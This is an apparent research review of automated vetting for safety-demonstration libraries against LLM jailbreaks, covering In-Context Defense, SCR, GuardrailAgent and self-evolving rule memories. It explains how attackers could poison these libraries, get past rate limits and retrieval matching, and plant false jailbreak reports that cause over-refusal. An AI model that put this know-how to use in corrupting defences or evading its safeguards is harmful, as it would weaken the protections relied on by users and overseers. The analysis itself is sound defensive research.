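# Automated vetting of safety demonstrations by red-teaming agents

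## Safety-demonstration libraries and the decision to admit an example

A safety demonstration is a risky request paired with a safe response, meant for a language model to imitate. A safety-demonstration library is a growing collection of these pairs. Developers either insert a few pairs into the model's input when a new request arrives, or train the model (or the filters around it) on them. They keep these libraries mainly to defend against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. New jailbreaks appear all the time, and adding an example is much quicker than retraining a model.

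A candidate is an example that someone has proposed for the library but nobody has yet admitted. Vetting is the decision to admit it, reject it or send it to a person. People can vet candidates, and perhaps a judge or a red-teaming agent can too. A judge is a language model that reads a text and returns a verdict or score on its safety. A red-teaming agent is a language model that uses tools and takes several steps to search for ways a system fails. Whether red-teaming agents can vet candidates with no human review is an open question. No published experiment seems to test exactly this, so the evidence has to come from partly similar systems.

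### How a few examples change a model's answers

If a language model is given three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, it will most likely supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning. The input has the form [x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x_new], where each x is a query and each y its answer, and the model continues the pattern by answering x_new. The model's weights don't change, so the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the input.

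Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, applied this to safety as In-Context Defense. They took harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of about 500, gave them to a model without any jailbreak, and kept the refusals. They then put one or two of these request-and-refusal pairs before every user's query, whatever its topic. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Against an attack that appends machine-optimised text to the request, the rate on Vicuna, a small open model, fell from 60% to 12% with one refusal and to 4% with two. Against an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, two refusals lowered Vicuna's rate only from 59% to 48%, though they lowered GPT-4's from 20% to 2%. When the attacker could optimise the added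 text with the refusals already in place, the refusals still lowered the average rate over three open models from 65% to 40%.

Why should one or two examples do so much? Wei and colleagues treat the model's output as a mixture, λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S, where P_H is a harmful way of answering, P_S a safe one, and λ the weight that safety training has left on the harmful one. Each safe demonstration is then evidence about which of the two is at work. It multiplies the odds in favour of P_S by at least e^Δ, where Δ measures how sharply the two differ on a typical response. To bring the expected harmfulness of the next answer within ε of the purely safe level, it is enough to show

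k ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln 1/(1 − λ) + ln 1/ε)

safe demonstrations. For harmful demonstrations, which pull the other way, the middle term becomes ln 1/λ, and that is large when λ is small. With λ and ε both at 0.01, the bound for an attacker is a little under twice the bound for a defender.

The derivation assumes that context shifts only the mix, not what either component would answer by itself. Under that assumption, adding a refusal to the context could never make a model less safe, but sometimes it seems to. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran In-Context Defense on six open models and measured the share of plainly unsafe requests, with no jailbreak attached, that each model answered. The share fell on three models and rose on three. It rose most on Mistral, from 28% to 35%. The rises on Gemma and Qwen were 1.5 percentage points or less, which is probably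 noise with a couple of hundred requests per model.

The effect of a safety demonstration also depends on the model and prompt it is used with. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, added three refusals to two kinds of system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places first). A role-style prompt told the model it was a safe assistant, and a task-style prompt told it to give safe responses. Under jailbreak attack on AdvBench, adding refusals to the role-style prompt raised the share of safe answers for three of four ordinary models, by up to 4.5 points. Adding them to the task-style prompt lowered it for three of the four, by up to 13.6 points. Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode lost 13 points with one prompt and 16 with the other. Averaged over four test sets, the effect of showing refusals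 was slightly negative even with the role-style prompt (−0.9 points, with a spread of 5.4). The early result therefore shows that refusals can help a lot, but it doesn't establish a general rule, and a vetter can't fully judge a candidate from its text alone.

### From a reported attack to a stored example

Suppose a user reports a new jailbreak. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly the following steps for a library that keeps a light human check. The developer applies the same disguise to a batch of other harmful requests, so that the library covers the method of attack and not just one instance. A model that refuses reliably then drafts a response to the plain form of each request. Each disguised request, paired with its drafted response, is a candidate for the library. If a candidate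 is admitted, software converts its request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it. When a later query arrives, the software finds the stored requests with the nearest vectors and adds those pairs, perhaps four of them, to the model's input.

Before admitting an example, a person or an agent has to check three things. The first is whether the reported request is actually risky, because a refusal is the wrong lesson if someone has complained about a harmless one. The second is whether the whole response is safe, since a text can open with an apology and then supply half of what the request asked for. Wei and colleagues had this problem when scoring attacks, so they supplemented a search for refusal phrases with a language-model judge and had people settle the conflicts. The third is whether the response fits the request it will be stored with, since the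 model that drafted the response saw the plain request and the library will store the disguised one.

Vetting also depends on provenance, the record of where an example came from and what was done to it. A candidate from a company's own testers and an identical one from an anonymous web form deserve different amounts of suspicion, but a vetter can tell them apart only if someone kept the record. Each candidate for this kind of library contains a working attack, and a language model that vets the candidate must read that attack. This exposes the model to prompt injection, which is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. A human reader might just find such text odd, but the vetting model might follow it.

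### What each kind of mistake costs

A false admission lets a harmful or defective candidate into the library. The risk is unsafe imitation, because the library now shows the model a bad answer as an example to copy. When an attacker causes a false admission on purpose, it is a form of poisoning, which means placing entries in a store or training set to change later behaviour.

Wei and colleagues measured the effect of harmful demonstrations with an attack that mirrors their defence, using harmful answers in place of refusals. On Vicuna, one harmful demonstration raised the attack success rate on AdvBench from 1% to 8%, five raised it to 45%, and ten to 87%. On GPT-4, the rate did not change with one demonstration, but it was 1% with five and 81% with twenty. When they placed two refusals ahead of the harmful demonstrations on Vicuna, the rate stayed at 1% with one harmful demonstration but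 still reached 56% with ten. One bad entry among sound ones may therefore have little effect, but several could have a large effect if the software retrieves them together, as it does with entries on the same subject.

A bad example can also do damage beyond its own subject. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a Gemini model eight pieces of harmful advice about finance or extreme sports, then asked it broad questions. When the advice appeared as documents to consult, under 1% of the answers were misaligned. When the same text appeared as earlier assistant answers to continue, the rate was 30 percentage points higher for finance and nearly 32 for sports. The gap stayed about the same when they removed every question close to money, physical risk or similar topics. Several other models showed no gap, so this is a risk only for some models. Still, a demonstration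 library presents its contents as earlier assistant answers, the format that produced the misalignment.

A false rejection keeps out a sound candidate and the protection it would have provided. Chen and colleagues report that one jailbreak succeeded 53% of the time against undefended models, about 41% against a fixed set of refusals, and 20% once the library held examples of that attack. Rejecting one such example out of a hundred would hardly matter, but a vetter that mistakes the attack's style for harm in the example would reject all hundred, and the library would lose that added protection.

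### Sound refusals and over-refusal

Even a library with no harmful entries can make a model worse by causing over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, a question that resembles a violent request only in its wording. Retrieval compounds the problem because a search for similar stored requests may well return ones about killing, and the model then sees several examples in a row that all end in refusal.

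The wording of the refusals matters a good deal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split safe responses into a stock statement of refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and the reasons for it. They put two safety demonstrations into the input of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from the over-refusal benchmark XSTest. The model answered 52% of them when the demonstrations included both the statement and the reasons, and 81% when they included only the reasons. Removing the statement raised its compliance with harmful requests on AdvBench only from 4% to 6%. A vetter that checks only whether a response is safe would pass both versions, even though including the statement reduced the share of harmless prompts answered by 29 percentage points.

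Kim and Kim also found that refusals can become tied to a particular word. They trained models on 256 harmful requests and added the stock statement only to the fifty or so that contained a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while its answers to "kill" and "steal" questions hardly changed. The experiment used training, not retrieval, but fifty entries is a small number for a library, and no entry would look wrong on its own.

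Ordinary quality tests don't show whether a defence makes a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Wei and colleagues called In-Context Defense harmless based on GLUE and MT-bench, which test language understanding and general helpfulness. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two other prompt-based defences. With these defences, models refused under 1% of questions on standard science, mathematics and coding benchmarks, but refusals on XSTest rose by 8 and 16 points. For In-Context Defense, Zhang and colleagues found smaller effects on harmless XSTest requests: full refusals rose from 6.8% to 11.7% on DeepSeek and from 0.8% to 3.6% on Phi, and fell slightly on Qwen. Before an example is admitted, the model should therefore be run with it in place on harmless requests that sound dangerous, to check which ones it stops answering.

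### The arithmetic of admission

In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, a vetter sees 1,000 candidates, 20 of them harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones.

| | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (20) | 2 | 18 |
| Sound (980) | 931 | 49 |

The library gains 933 entries, two of which are harmful. A reviewer who samples 50 of the new entries at random has roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding at least one of the two. Of the 67 rejected candidates, 49 are sound. A reviewer with an hour to spare would therefore recover a fair amount of lost protection by reading the rejects, but would probably find no harmful entries by sampling the admissions.

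The result also depends on who is submitting. If p is the harmful share of candidates, c the share of those that the vetter catches, and r the share of sound ones that it rejects, then the harmful share of what gets in is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − r)].

When p is 2%, 0.2% of the new entries are harmful. If p rises to 20%, as it occasionally might with an open submission form, 2.6% are harmful, twelve times as much with the same vetter.

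An attacker has no reason to stop after one attempt. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one of ten gets in is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Twenty-two attempts raise it to 90%. An attacker who wants a cluster of bad entries on one subject can expect about five from fifty attempts. A better vetter helps, but an attacker can offset the improvement by trying more often. At a 99% catch rate, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds falls to about 10%, but about 105 attempts raise the chance back to 65%.

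The 65% figure rests on the strong assumption that attempts are independent, and it could be too high or too low if they aren't. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, resubmitting exact copies doesn't help the attacker. If its misses come from a fixed blind spot, most harmful ideas will fail however often someone submits them, and a few will always pass. But an attacker who learns from each rejection, especially one that comes with reasons, can improve the next attempt, and then 65% is too low.

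A rate limit that allows three attempts instead of ten lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 65% to 27%. The chance per attempt doesn't change, so a limit of three a day only spreads the ten attempts over four days, and an attacker with ten accounts doesn't have to wait.

A memory of past rejections is more effective, provided it detects rewordings as well as copies. If it detected every rewording, ten variants of the same candidate would count as one attempt, and the attacker's chance of success would return to 10%. If it detected half of them and the rest were vetted afresh, the chance would be about 43%. However, the memory would also disadvantage honest contributors. Some of the 49 sound candidates would have passed on a second reading, but blocking resubmission would make their rejection permanent. Worse, a sound demonstration against a jailbreak has to contain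 that jailbreak, so it will look much like the harmful candidates the vetter has already rejected. An attacker could exploit this by submitting bad examples of a new attack until the memory starts blocking good ones.

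## Safety Context Retrieval, a library that keeps a human check

The arithmetic above assumes that outsiders can submit finished examples. Safety Context Retrieval (SCR), the defence by Chen and colleagues described earlier, gives outsiders less influence. They can report an attack, but the developer's software writes the examples, and a person checks the responses. SCR seems to be the closest published system to a safety-demonstration library with human vetting, so it helps show what an agent would have to take over. Chen and colleagues presented it in 2025 as a workshop poster at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

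### How the library grows

To start the library, the software stores N plainly worded harmful requests, each with a safe response from a trusted model F_S, as [pₖ, F_S(pₖ)]. It treats a new attack as a function a that turns any plain request p into a disguised one, a(p), and adds n entries of the form

[a(pⱼ), F_S(pⱼ)], for j = 1, …, n.

Most safety-trained models refuse a harmful request in plain words, and the jailbreak can't fool the trusted model, which sees only pⱼ.

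For a query q, a retrieval model finds the K nearest entries, c₁ to c_K, and the protected model f produces f([c₁, …, c_K, q]). SCR does this for every query, with no separate step to decide whether the query is an attack, so K refusals precede even a harmless question.

In the experiments, N was 50,000, n was 100 and K was 4. The initial entries came from WildJailbreak, a public dataset that pairs harmful requests with refusals. For each new attack, Chen and colleagues added 100 examples with automatically generated refusals. They took the requests from the benchmark for Rapid Response, a defence that trains on a few examples of each new attack.

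SCR does not change the protected model's weights, so one library can serve several models. However, its retrieval model has about 7 billion parameters, roughly as many as the models it protected, and raised GPU memory use from 30 to 60 gigabytes. The time for one set of test questions rose from 49 to 81 seconds.

How SCR presents its examples also matters. Liu and colleagues found that bad advice did the most damage when it appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers. SCR puts its examples inside the user's message, as labelled text after an instruction to help safely and ethically. This format falls between earlier answers and documents to consult, so the risk of broad misalignment may be smaller than for a library that inserts real conversation turns. The instruction is a little confusing because it introduces the refusals as "examples of what you should not do". The model has to infer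 that it should copy the refusals and not fulfil the requests.

### Protection against known and new attacks

Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B against four common attacks and three that stood in for newly discovered ones. SCR used its initial entries against the common attacks, and also used the 100 special entries against the other three. One of those three translates the request into another language, another, Skeleton Key, persuades the model to relax its own rules, and the third, ReNeLLM, hides the request inside an ordinary-looking task. The table gives the average attack success rate over the three models, in percent.

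| Attack | No defence | In-Context Defense | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimised added text | 34.9 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| Fifty harmful demonstrations | 45.4 | 20.3 | 7.4 |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 33.3 | 21.5 | 15.9 |
| Branching search over rewrites (TAP) | 29.8 | 17.9 | 10.1 |
| Translation | 13.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3 | 20.3 | 9.7 |

SCR did better than a fixed set of refusals in every row. This seems to be partly because its examples match the attack. When Chen and colleagues gave the models a fixed set of refusals of ReNeLLM requests and then attacked with Skeleton Key, the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time, no better than with ordinary refusals. They didn't report how SCR does against the three new attacks with only its initial entries, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from the 100 additions.

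The averages don't show that SCR was less effective for Qwen against the Skeleton Key attack. SCR lowered the attack's success rate from 52% to 10% on Llama and from 65% to 18% on Mistral, but only from 43% to 33% on Qwen. With three retrieved examples instead of four, Qwen's rate was 44%, slightly worse than with no defence. Each figure is based on about 100 test prompts, so a ten-point difference could be partly chance.

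Some of the numbers also seem inconsistent. The main results give ReNeLLM a 15% success rate on Qwen, while a second table gives 21% for what looks like the same setting. The second table's figures would raise the three-model average from 9.7% to 12.0%. A preliminary study in the same paper reports that four examples brought average success below 10%, which doesn't fit the final 20.4% for Skeleton Key. These discrepancies don't reverse the result, but they make the exact percentages unreliable.

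A more general problem is how to count a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared several ways of scoring the same kinds of attack. A keyword search counted 96.0% of attacks in less widely used languages as successful, while a language-model judge counted 2.7%. The study also found that asking repeatedly can bring out an unsafe answer after an initial refusal. Chen and colleagues used one classifier and scored one answer per prompt, always the model's most probable continuation, so their figures don't measure the effect of asking repeatedly. The translation row is the least certain, because the classifier's instructions exclude answers that an English speaker couldn't easily recognise as harmful, and Chen and colleagues don't report whether anyone translated the answers back into English before scoring.

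These models are old and small, and nobody seems to have published a test of SCR on newer or larger ones. The closest evidence comes from *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which ran ReNeLLM against Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size. The model answered 77% of the harmful requests, so the attack still works on at least some newer small models. A guard that, like SCR, uses stored cases lowered the rate to 11%. This is encouraging for retrieval, although the guard blocks requests rather than showing the model examples to copy.

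Wang and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they tested prompt styles. On Qwen3-8B under attack, adding three fixed refusals to a task-style prompt lowered the share of safe answers from 93.1% to 82.4%. SCR also uses a task-style instruction. Its retrieved refusals are more relevant than three fixed ones and might well avoid the problem, but someone would have to test this.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that a single fixed safety demonstration, placed at the end of the input, substantially reduced the success of attacks that fill the input with harmful examples. The experiments covered open models and models available only through an API. So demonstrations can still protect some commercial models, at least against attacks that use demonstrations.

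### What the person checks

In describing the algorithm, Chen and colleagues write that SCR can run automatically with "minimal human auditing" of the safety of F_S(pⱼ). In their limitations section, they write that adding new samples requires "a degree of human oversight", because automatically generated responses may sometimes be poor. Although the two statements are compatible, the human check that sounds like a formality in the first is a condition for using the system in the second.

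In both cases the person reads what the trusted model wrote and decides whether it is good enough. That is only one of the three checks an example needs before admission. The second, that the request is risky, is mostly met already because the software draws its requests from a set of known harmful ones. But nobody is assigned to check the third, that the response fits the disguised request beside it. One of the refusals printed in the paper declines to "enhance the code", which sounds like a reply to the disguise, so the trusted model may sometimes have read disguised requests. If so, it would lose the protection that the algorithm gives it.

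The paper doesn't specify whether this person reads every response or a sample, what standard they apply, or what happens to a response that fails. It also doesn't specify who decides that a reported prompt is a new attack, or who turns that one prompt into a function that can disguise any request. These last two steps come before the audit and probably need more judgement than the audit does.

The paper reports no human audit in its experiments, so the success rates in the table appear to come from a library that software filled without review. This doesn't show that the check is unnecessary, because the requests came from research datasets and nobody was trying to get a bad entry in. The results suggest that automatically generated refusals are good enough to copy when the inputs are trustworthy.

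At half a minute per response, a person could read all 100 additions for a new attack in 50 minutes, but the 50,000 initial entries would take over 400 hours. A developer who faces one new attack a week could therefore have a person read everything new, and would need an agent mainly for the initial entries or if attacks came much faster. Reading only a sample saves time but can easily miss defective responses. If five of the 100 new responses are defective, a reviewer who reads ten at random has a 42% chance of seeing at least one of them.

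Even a full reading would miss some problems. Suppose an attacker reports an ordinary format, such as a request to fill in a spreadsheet, as a new jailbreak, and includes a harmful request to make the report convincing. If the developer accepts the report, the software puts 100 harmful requests into the spreadsheet format and stores each with a refusal. Each refusal correctly answers the request that the trusted model saw, so they all pass the audit. The library then holds 100 examples of refusing spreadsheet tasks, and people with harmless spreadsheets may get refusals. This is an inference from the algorithm, and nobody seems to have tried it.

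Planting a harmful response is harder, because the trusted model writes all the responses. An attacker would have to compromise that model, corrupt the starting dataset or gain direct access to the library. SCR's human check therefore covers the part of an entry that is hardest for outsiders to influence. A better check would also cover the request and the pair as a whole, for instance by running harmless requests in the reported format. A red-teaming agent might run this test instead of a person.

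### How retrieval concentrates the effect of a few entries

A library of 50,000 entries is useful against a new attack only if the software can find the few entries that deal with it. Chen and colleagues tested this with libraries of 500 to 50,000 entries. They added a handful of entries for one attack, sent requests disguised by the same attack, and counted how many of the four retrieved entries belonged to it. For Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, the share was close to 100% once the library held 8 to 16 such entries, even among 50,000 others. The share was lower for translation, which they attributed to some multilingual requests already in the library.

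This is probably because these attacks wrap very different requests in much the same text, so two wrapped requests resemble each other more than either resembles its own plain form. An attacker who changes the wrapping enough may therefore escape the match. *SafetyMem* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a later defence that generates difficult variants of attacks in advance, which might help against such changes.

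Sixteen entries are only 0.03% of a 50,000-entry library, but for queries in the matching style they can fill all four places, leaving the other entries no influence on the answer. A developer wants this when the sixteen are sound. It seems to follow that an equally small share of bad entries could dominate the queries they resemble. This is an inference, because the retrieval test used only sound entries and measured which ones came up, not how the model would respond to bad ones.

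If the inference is right, the overall share of bad entries is a poor measure of a library's safety. A reviewer who read 500 of the 50,000 entries at random would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one of the sixteen bad entries, but users who sent the matching kind of query would encounter them almost every time.

The danger depends on how many sound entries the library holds in the same style as the bad ones. Suppose it already holds 100 sound entries in the style of the sixteen bad ones, and the software in effect picks four of the 116 at random. Then 55% of matching queries would retrieve no bad entry, 36% would retrieve one, and 9% would retrieve two or more. In practice the picks aren't random, and an attacker could word the bad entries to match the expected queries more closely. Still, sound entries make bad ones less likely to be retrieved, so a few bad entries can do the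 most harm in styles that the library doesn't yet cover.

It's less clear what one bad entry among three sound ones would do. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) notes that existing jailbreak research has focused on sets of demonstrations that are all harmful. In Wei and colleagues' one mixed case, a single harmful demonstration after two refusals had no measurable effect on Vicuna, but this result comes from only one old model.

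Choi and colleagues come closest to testing the inference. Their guard, Membrane, has a memory of rules that each give conditions for blocking a kind of request and for allowing a similar harmless one. For each query, the software retrieves some rules, a language model discards those that don't apply, and the guard uses the rest to decide whether to block the query. They built the memory from 80 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, then poisoned it at rates of 10% and 20%.

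When the attacker had to go through the normal learning process, the bad rules had a retrieval rate of only 2.3% to 7.5%. At the 20% poisoning rate, the share of harmful requests that got an answer rose from 2.1% to 2.5%, and false refusals of harmless ones rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. An attacker who could write directly into the memory raised false refusals to 32.1%, but even then no more than 2.5% of harmful requests got an answer.

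The test can't settle whether the inference is right, because Choi and colleagues don't give retrieval rates by topic. The bad rules were retrieved less often than their share of the memory would suggest, but that rate is an average over all test queries, and the inference is about the queries that the bad rules resemble. Choi and colleagues describe the rise in false refusals as limited to particular topics, which is what we would expect if the bad rules were retrieved mostly for those topics.

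SCR may also be more exposed to poisoning than Membrane. Membrane's guard treats a retrieved rule as background information, whereas SCR shows the protected model an answer to copy. SCR also lacks a second model to discard poor matches, a step that removed 33% to 44% of the bad rules Membrane retrieved. However, Membrane's memory is tiny compared with a library of 50,000 entries, and a 20% poisoning rate is far higher than most attackers could achieve in a library that size.

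The most useful result for a library may be about provenance. When Choi and colleagues gave unvetted rules a tenth of the normal weight in retrieval, the bad ones stopped appearing and false refusals returned to 10.8%. This worked because the software ranks rules by similarity times weight, and similarity runs from 0 to 1. An unvetted rule can therefore score at most 0.1, which almost any vetted rule will beat. The weighting would also keep out sound unvetted rules, so somebody or something still has to decide when a rule should get full weight.

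### What the usefulness tests missed

Chen and colleagues describe SCR as harmless to ordinary use because the models did about as well with it as without it on three standard tests. The average score went from 64.4% to 68.0% on coding problems, from 70.3% to 69.1% on school mathematics, and stayed at 63.3% on general knowledge. The coding average combines a drop for Llama, from 62% to 57%, with a rise for Qwen, from 67% to 79%. Chen and colleagues attribute such changes to random variation, but Qwen's 12-point rise is large for random variation.

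SCR's three tests, like those behind the same claim for In-Context Defense, don't measure over-refusal, so SCR could pass them and still cause it. Self-Reminder, a standing instruction to behave responsibly that Chen and colleagues compared with SCR, was one of the two defences that raised XSTest refusals in *Beyond the Prompt*. With Self-Reminder, refusals rose on two of the three models and fell slightly on the third.

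SCR may lead a model to refuse harmless requests that share the format of a known attack. ReNeLLM disguises harmful requests as everyday office or programming tasks, and SCR stores these disguised requests with refusals. If someone sends a real task in the same format, SCR will probably retrieve four refusals of what looks like the same request. Some of the refusals that Chen and colleagues print are apologies without reasons, which Kim and Kim linked to more over-refusal. The coding scores are mildly reassuring, since a model that refused most code tasks could hardly have scored so well, but Chen and colleagues don't say whether the library held the ReNeLLM entries during that test.

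Choi and colleagues argue that any store that holds only attacks or refusals will tend to block harmless requests that resemble them. Their results support this only in part. In ordinary chat, a guard with such a memory refused 3% to 4% of these harmless requests, about the same as Membrane. On tasks for agents with tools, two other memory-based guards refused 28% to 53% of the harmless tasks, compared with 7% to 14% for Membrane. Membrane learns from harmful and harmless requests in pairs, and when they removed this procedure, its false refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 15.3% in chat and from 6.3% to 26.2% for agents.

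SCR has no such pairs. A developer could easily add some by writing twenty or so harmless requests in the format of each new attack and storing them with ordinary helpful answers. But this would make vetting harder. Every response in the library is currently a refusal, so it should be safe to copy whatever the request. If the library also contained helpful answers, someone could mislabel a harmful request as harmless and let in a harmful answer with it.

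## Three defences that add to their own libraries automatically

SCR still has a person check the refusals before they enter the library, but three other published defences skip this step. GuardrailAgent collects known jailbreaks and compares new requests with them. A self-evolving rule memory writes a new rule when an attack gets through. Rapid Response, the oldest of the three, turns one observed jailbreak into up to a thousand training examples for a filter.

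The three defences store attacks, or rules about attacks, rather than safety demonstrations in the strict sense. A bad entry can therefore make a defence block harmless requests or miss harmful ones, but it doesn't give the protected model a harmful answer to copy. The defences rely on judges and similarity scores, and none has a red-teaming agent test a candidate entry before adding it. They are still useful evidence because software decides what enters the store in all three.

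### Popularity as a sign of quality

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu et al., 2026) describes a filter made of two agents, both running on GPT-4.1-mini. The input agent checks a request before the protected model sees it, and the output agent checks the response. The agents consult three knowledge bases. One holds about 2,400 jailbreak prompts, another summaries of attack methods from 30 research papers, and the third about 900 harmful responses that past jailbreaks produced.

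When a request arrives, the input agent finds the three stored prompts that resemble it most and blocks the request if the match is close. Otherwise it compares the request with the summaries of attack methods. If the request passes both comparisons, the protected model responds. The output agent lets a refusal through and compares any other response with stored harmful responses.

Software fills all three stores. It finds the prompts and responses by searching Hugging Face, a public site for models and datasets, for titles related to jailbreaks. It ranks the results by signals such as likes and downloads, then copies the relevant fields from the top datasets. Chang and colleagues treat popularity as a practical stand-in for quality. This is a reasonable way to choose a dataset, since a widely used one has had many readers who could report problems. But popularity is measured for the whole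 dataset, so it can't distinguish good entries from bad ones. A dataset also keeps its likes when its owner changes the contents.

GuardrailAgent's false alarms suggest that some bad entries got into its library. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless requests, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. Chang and colleagues print two of the sixteen mistakes. In one, the request is for a simple coding challenge for interns, and the closest stored "jailbreak" is a prompt for the model to act as a coding mentor. In the other, a request for a day's itinerary in Rome matches a template for planning an adventure trip.

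Chang and colleagues attribute these errors to cautious matching against old jailbreaks. However, the printed parts of both stored prompts contain nothing harmful. The omitted parts might be harmful, but a simpler explanation is that neither prompt was ever a jailbreak. Both came from a well-known public collection, and the software copied them without anyone reading them.

The 1.6% may also understate the problem. Both printed mistakes involve role-play requests, which make up only about a tenth of the test set. If the other fourteen mistakes did too, GuardrailAgent would be flagging about 16% of harmless role-play. Most of the other requests are plainly innocent, such as an email asking a professor for an extension, so the 1.6% doesn't measure over-refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

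### What the detection rate measures

With ChatGLM3-6B as the protected model, the input agent detected 93.1% of jailbreak prompts, and the output agent raised the total to 93.9%. Llama Guard 4, the best existing filter in the comparison, detected 72.0%. The input agent's rate was 90.9% with Vicuna and 92.0% with GPT-3.5.

Chang and colleagues chose these three models because they have weak safety training, which makes it easier to see how much the filter contributes. But all three date from 2023, and a current model would refuse many of the same attacks without the filter. The experiment therefore shows how many attacks GuardrailAgent recognises, but not how much protection it would add to a newer model.

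Its stores also already covered many of the attack methods. The summaries cover the papers that introduced several of the tested attacks, including PAIR and TAP, and the prompt store contains jailbreaks that PAIR produced. Even so, the defence caught only 70% to 77% of PAIR attacks, depending on the protected model. It caught 87.5% of prompts from WildJailbreak, which was not a source for its stores.

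Detection also depends on the model behind the agents. When Chang and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash, input detection fell from 93.1% to 85.6%. A developer who upgrades or replaces the model behind a vetter would have to measure the vetter's accuracy again, even if the library hasn't changed.

Chang and colleagues also tested evasion by prompt injection and by rewording. In the rewording test, a language model substituted synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts until each no longer resembled the stored prompts or 20 rounds had passed. Only 232 escaped the match with stored prompts. The comparison with attack methods caught most of those, and 48 (3.3%) got past the input agent. Without rewording, 6.9% had got through. The rate may have fallen because the changes damaged the attacks. The result favours storing descriptions of attack methods alongside examples, since a prompt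 that escapes one store may still match the other. However, the attacker in this test tried to evade only the stored prompts, and one who tried to evade both stores would probably do better.

### Learning from missed attacks

GuardrailAgent can also use its own mistakes to expand its prompt store. If the input agent lets a request through and the output agent then flags the response, the software saves the request as a candidate for the store. Chang and colleagues describe no further test for candidates, and the whole process runs without human intervention.

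To measure this loop alone, they emptied the input agent's stores and turned off updates from outside. The input agent detected 3.3% of attacks at first. After about 90 attack prompts, averaged over three runs, it detected 80.0%. Most of the gain came from attacks that reuse a fixed template, some of which it detected nearly every time after a few examples. It was much worse at learning to recognise PAIR and TAP, because those attacks rewrite the prompt each time.

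The loop can learn only from the misses that the output agent detects, and it seems to detect few once the stores are full. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues kept only the prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer from ChatGLM3-6B. The input agent missed 13.7% of these, and the output agent caught 15.9% of those misses. At these rates, about 137 of every 1,000 such prompts would get past the input agent. About 22 of them would become candidates, and the other 115 would succeed without the system learning from them.

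Errors in the other direction may be harder to undo. If the output agent mistakes a harmless response for a harmful one, the software stores a harmless request as a jailbreak, and the input agent starts to block similar requests. The protected model never answers a blocked request, so the system gets no response that might reveal the mistake. Chang and colleagues couldn't have detected this in their experiment, because they sent only attacks through the loop and measured only how many it caught.

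### A memory that writes its own rules

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a defence that stores short rules instead of examples. Each rule names a method of attack, describes it, and tells the model to refuse. For example, one rule tells the model to give no step-by-step content when a request uses nested role-play to ask for harmful instructions. The rule doesn't mention the harmful topic, so it can apply to nested role-play on any subject.

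The memory starts empty. For each request, a classifier chooses an existing label, "other" or "benign". The software retrieves up to two matching rules, and a model decides whether to allow the request, refuse it softly or refuse it outright. After the protected model answers, a judge scores the answer for harm from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as a successful attack. If the classifier didn't label the request benign, a model then writes a rule against the method.

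Before saving the rule, the software compares its meaning with that of the existing rules and discards it if it is a duplicate. The memory holds up to four rules per label. Hu and Hooi don't explain whether a fifth rule replaces an old one or is rejected, but a limit of two worked almost as well as four in their tests. They acknowledge that the system cannot remove outdated rules or settle conflicts between rules, which could become a problem as the memory grows.

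They tested the system with AdvBench requests in four disguises. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. The table gives the attack success rate in percent without and with the defence.

| Disguise | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 14.6 → 3.5 | 28.0 → 3.1 | 25.7 → 0.1 |
| Coding task (CodeChameleon) | 57.0 → 1.4 | 58.0 → 1.9 | 5.1 → 0.8 |
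| Everyday task (ReNeLLM) | 27.0 → 1.1 | 20.7 → 0.8 | 28.5 → 0.1 |
| Scrambled text (FlipAttack) | 30.4 → 0.4 | 45.0 → 0.2 | 10.3 → 0.1 |

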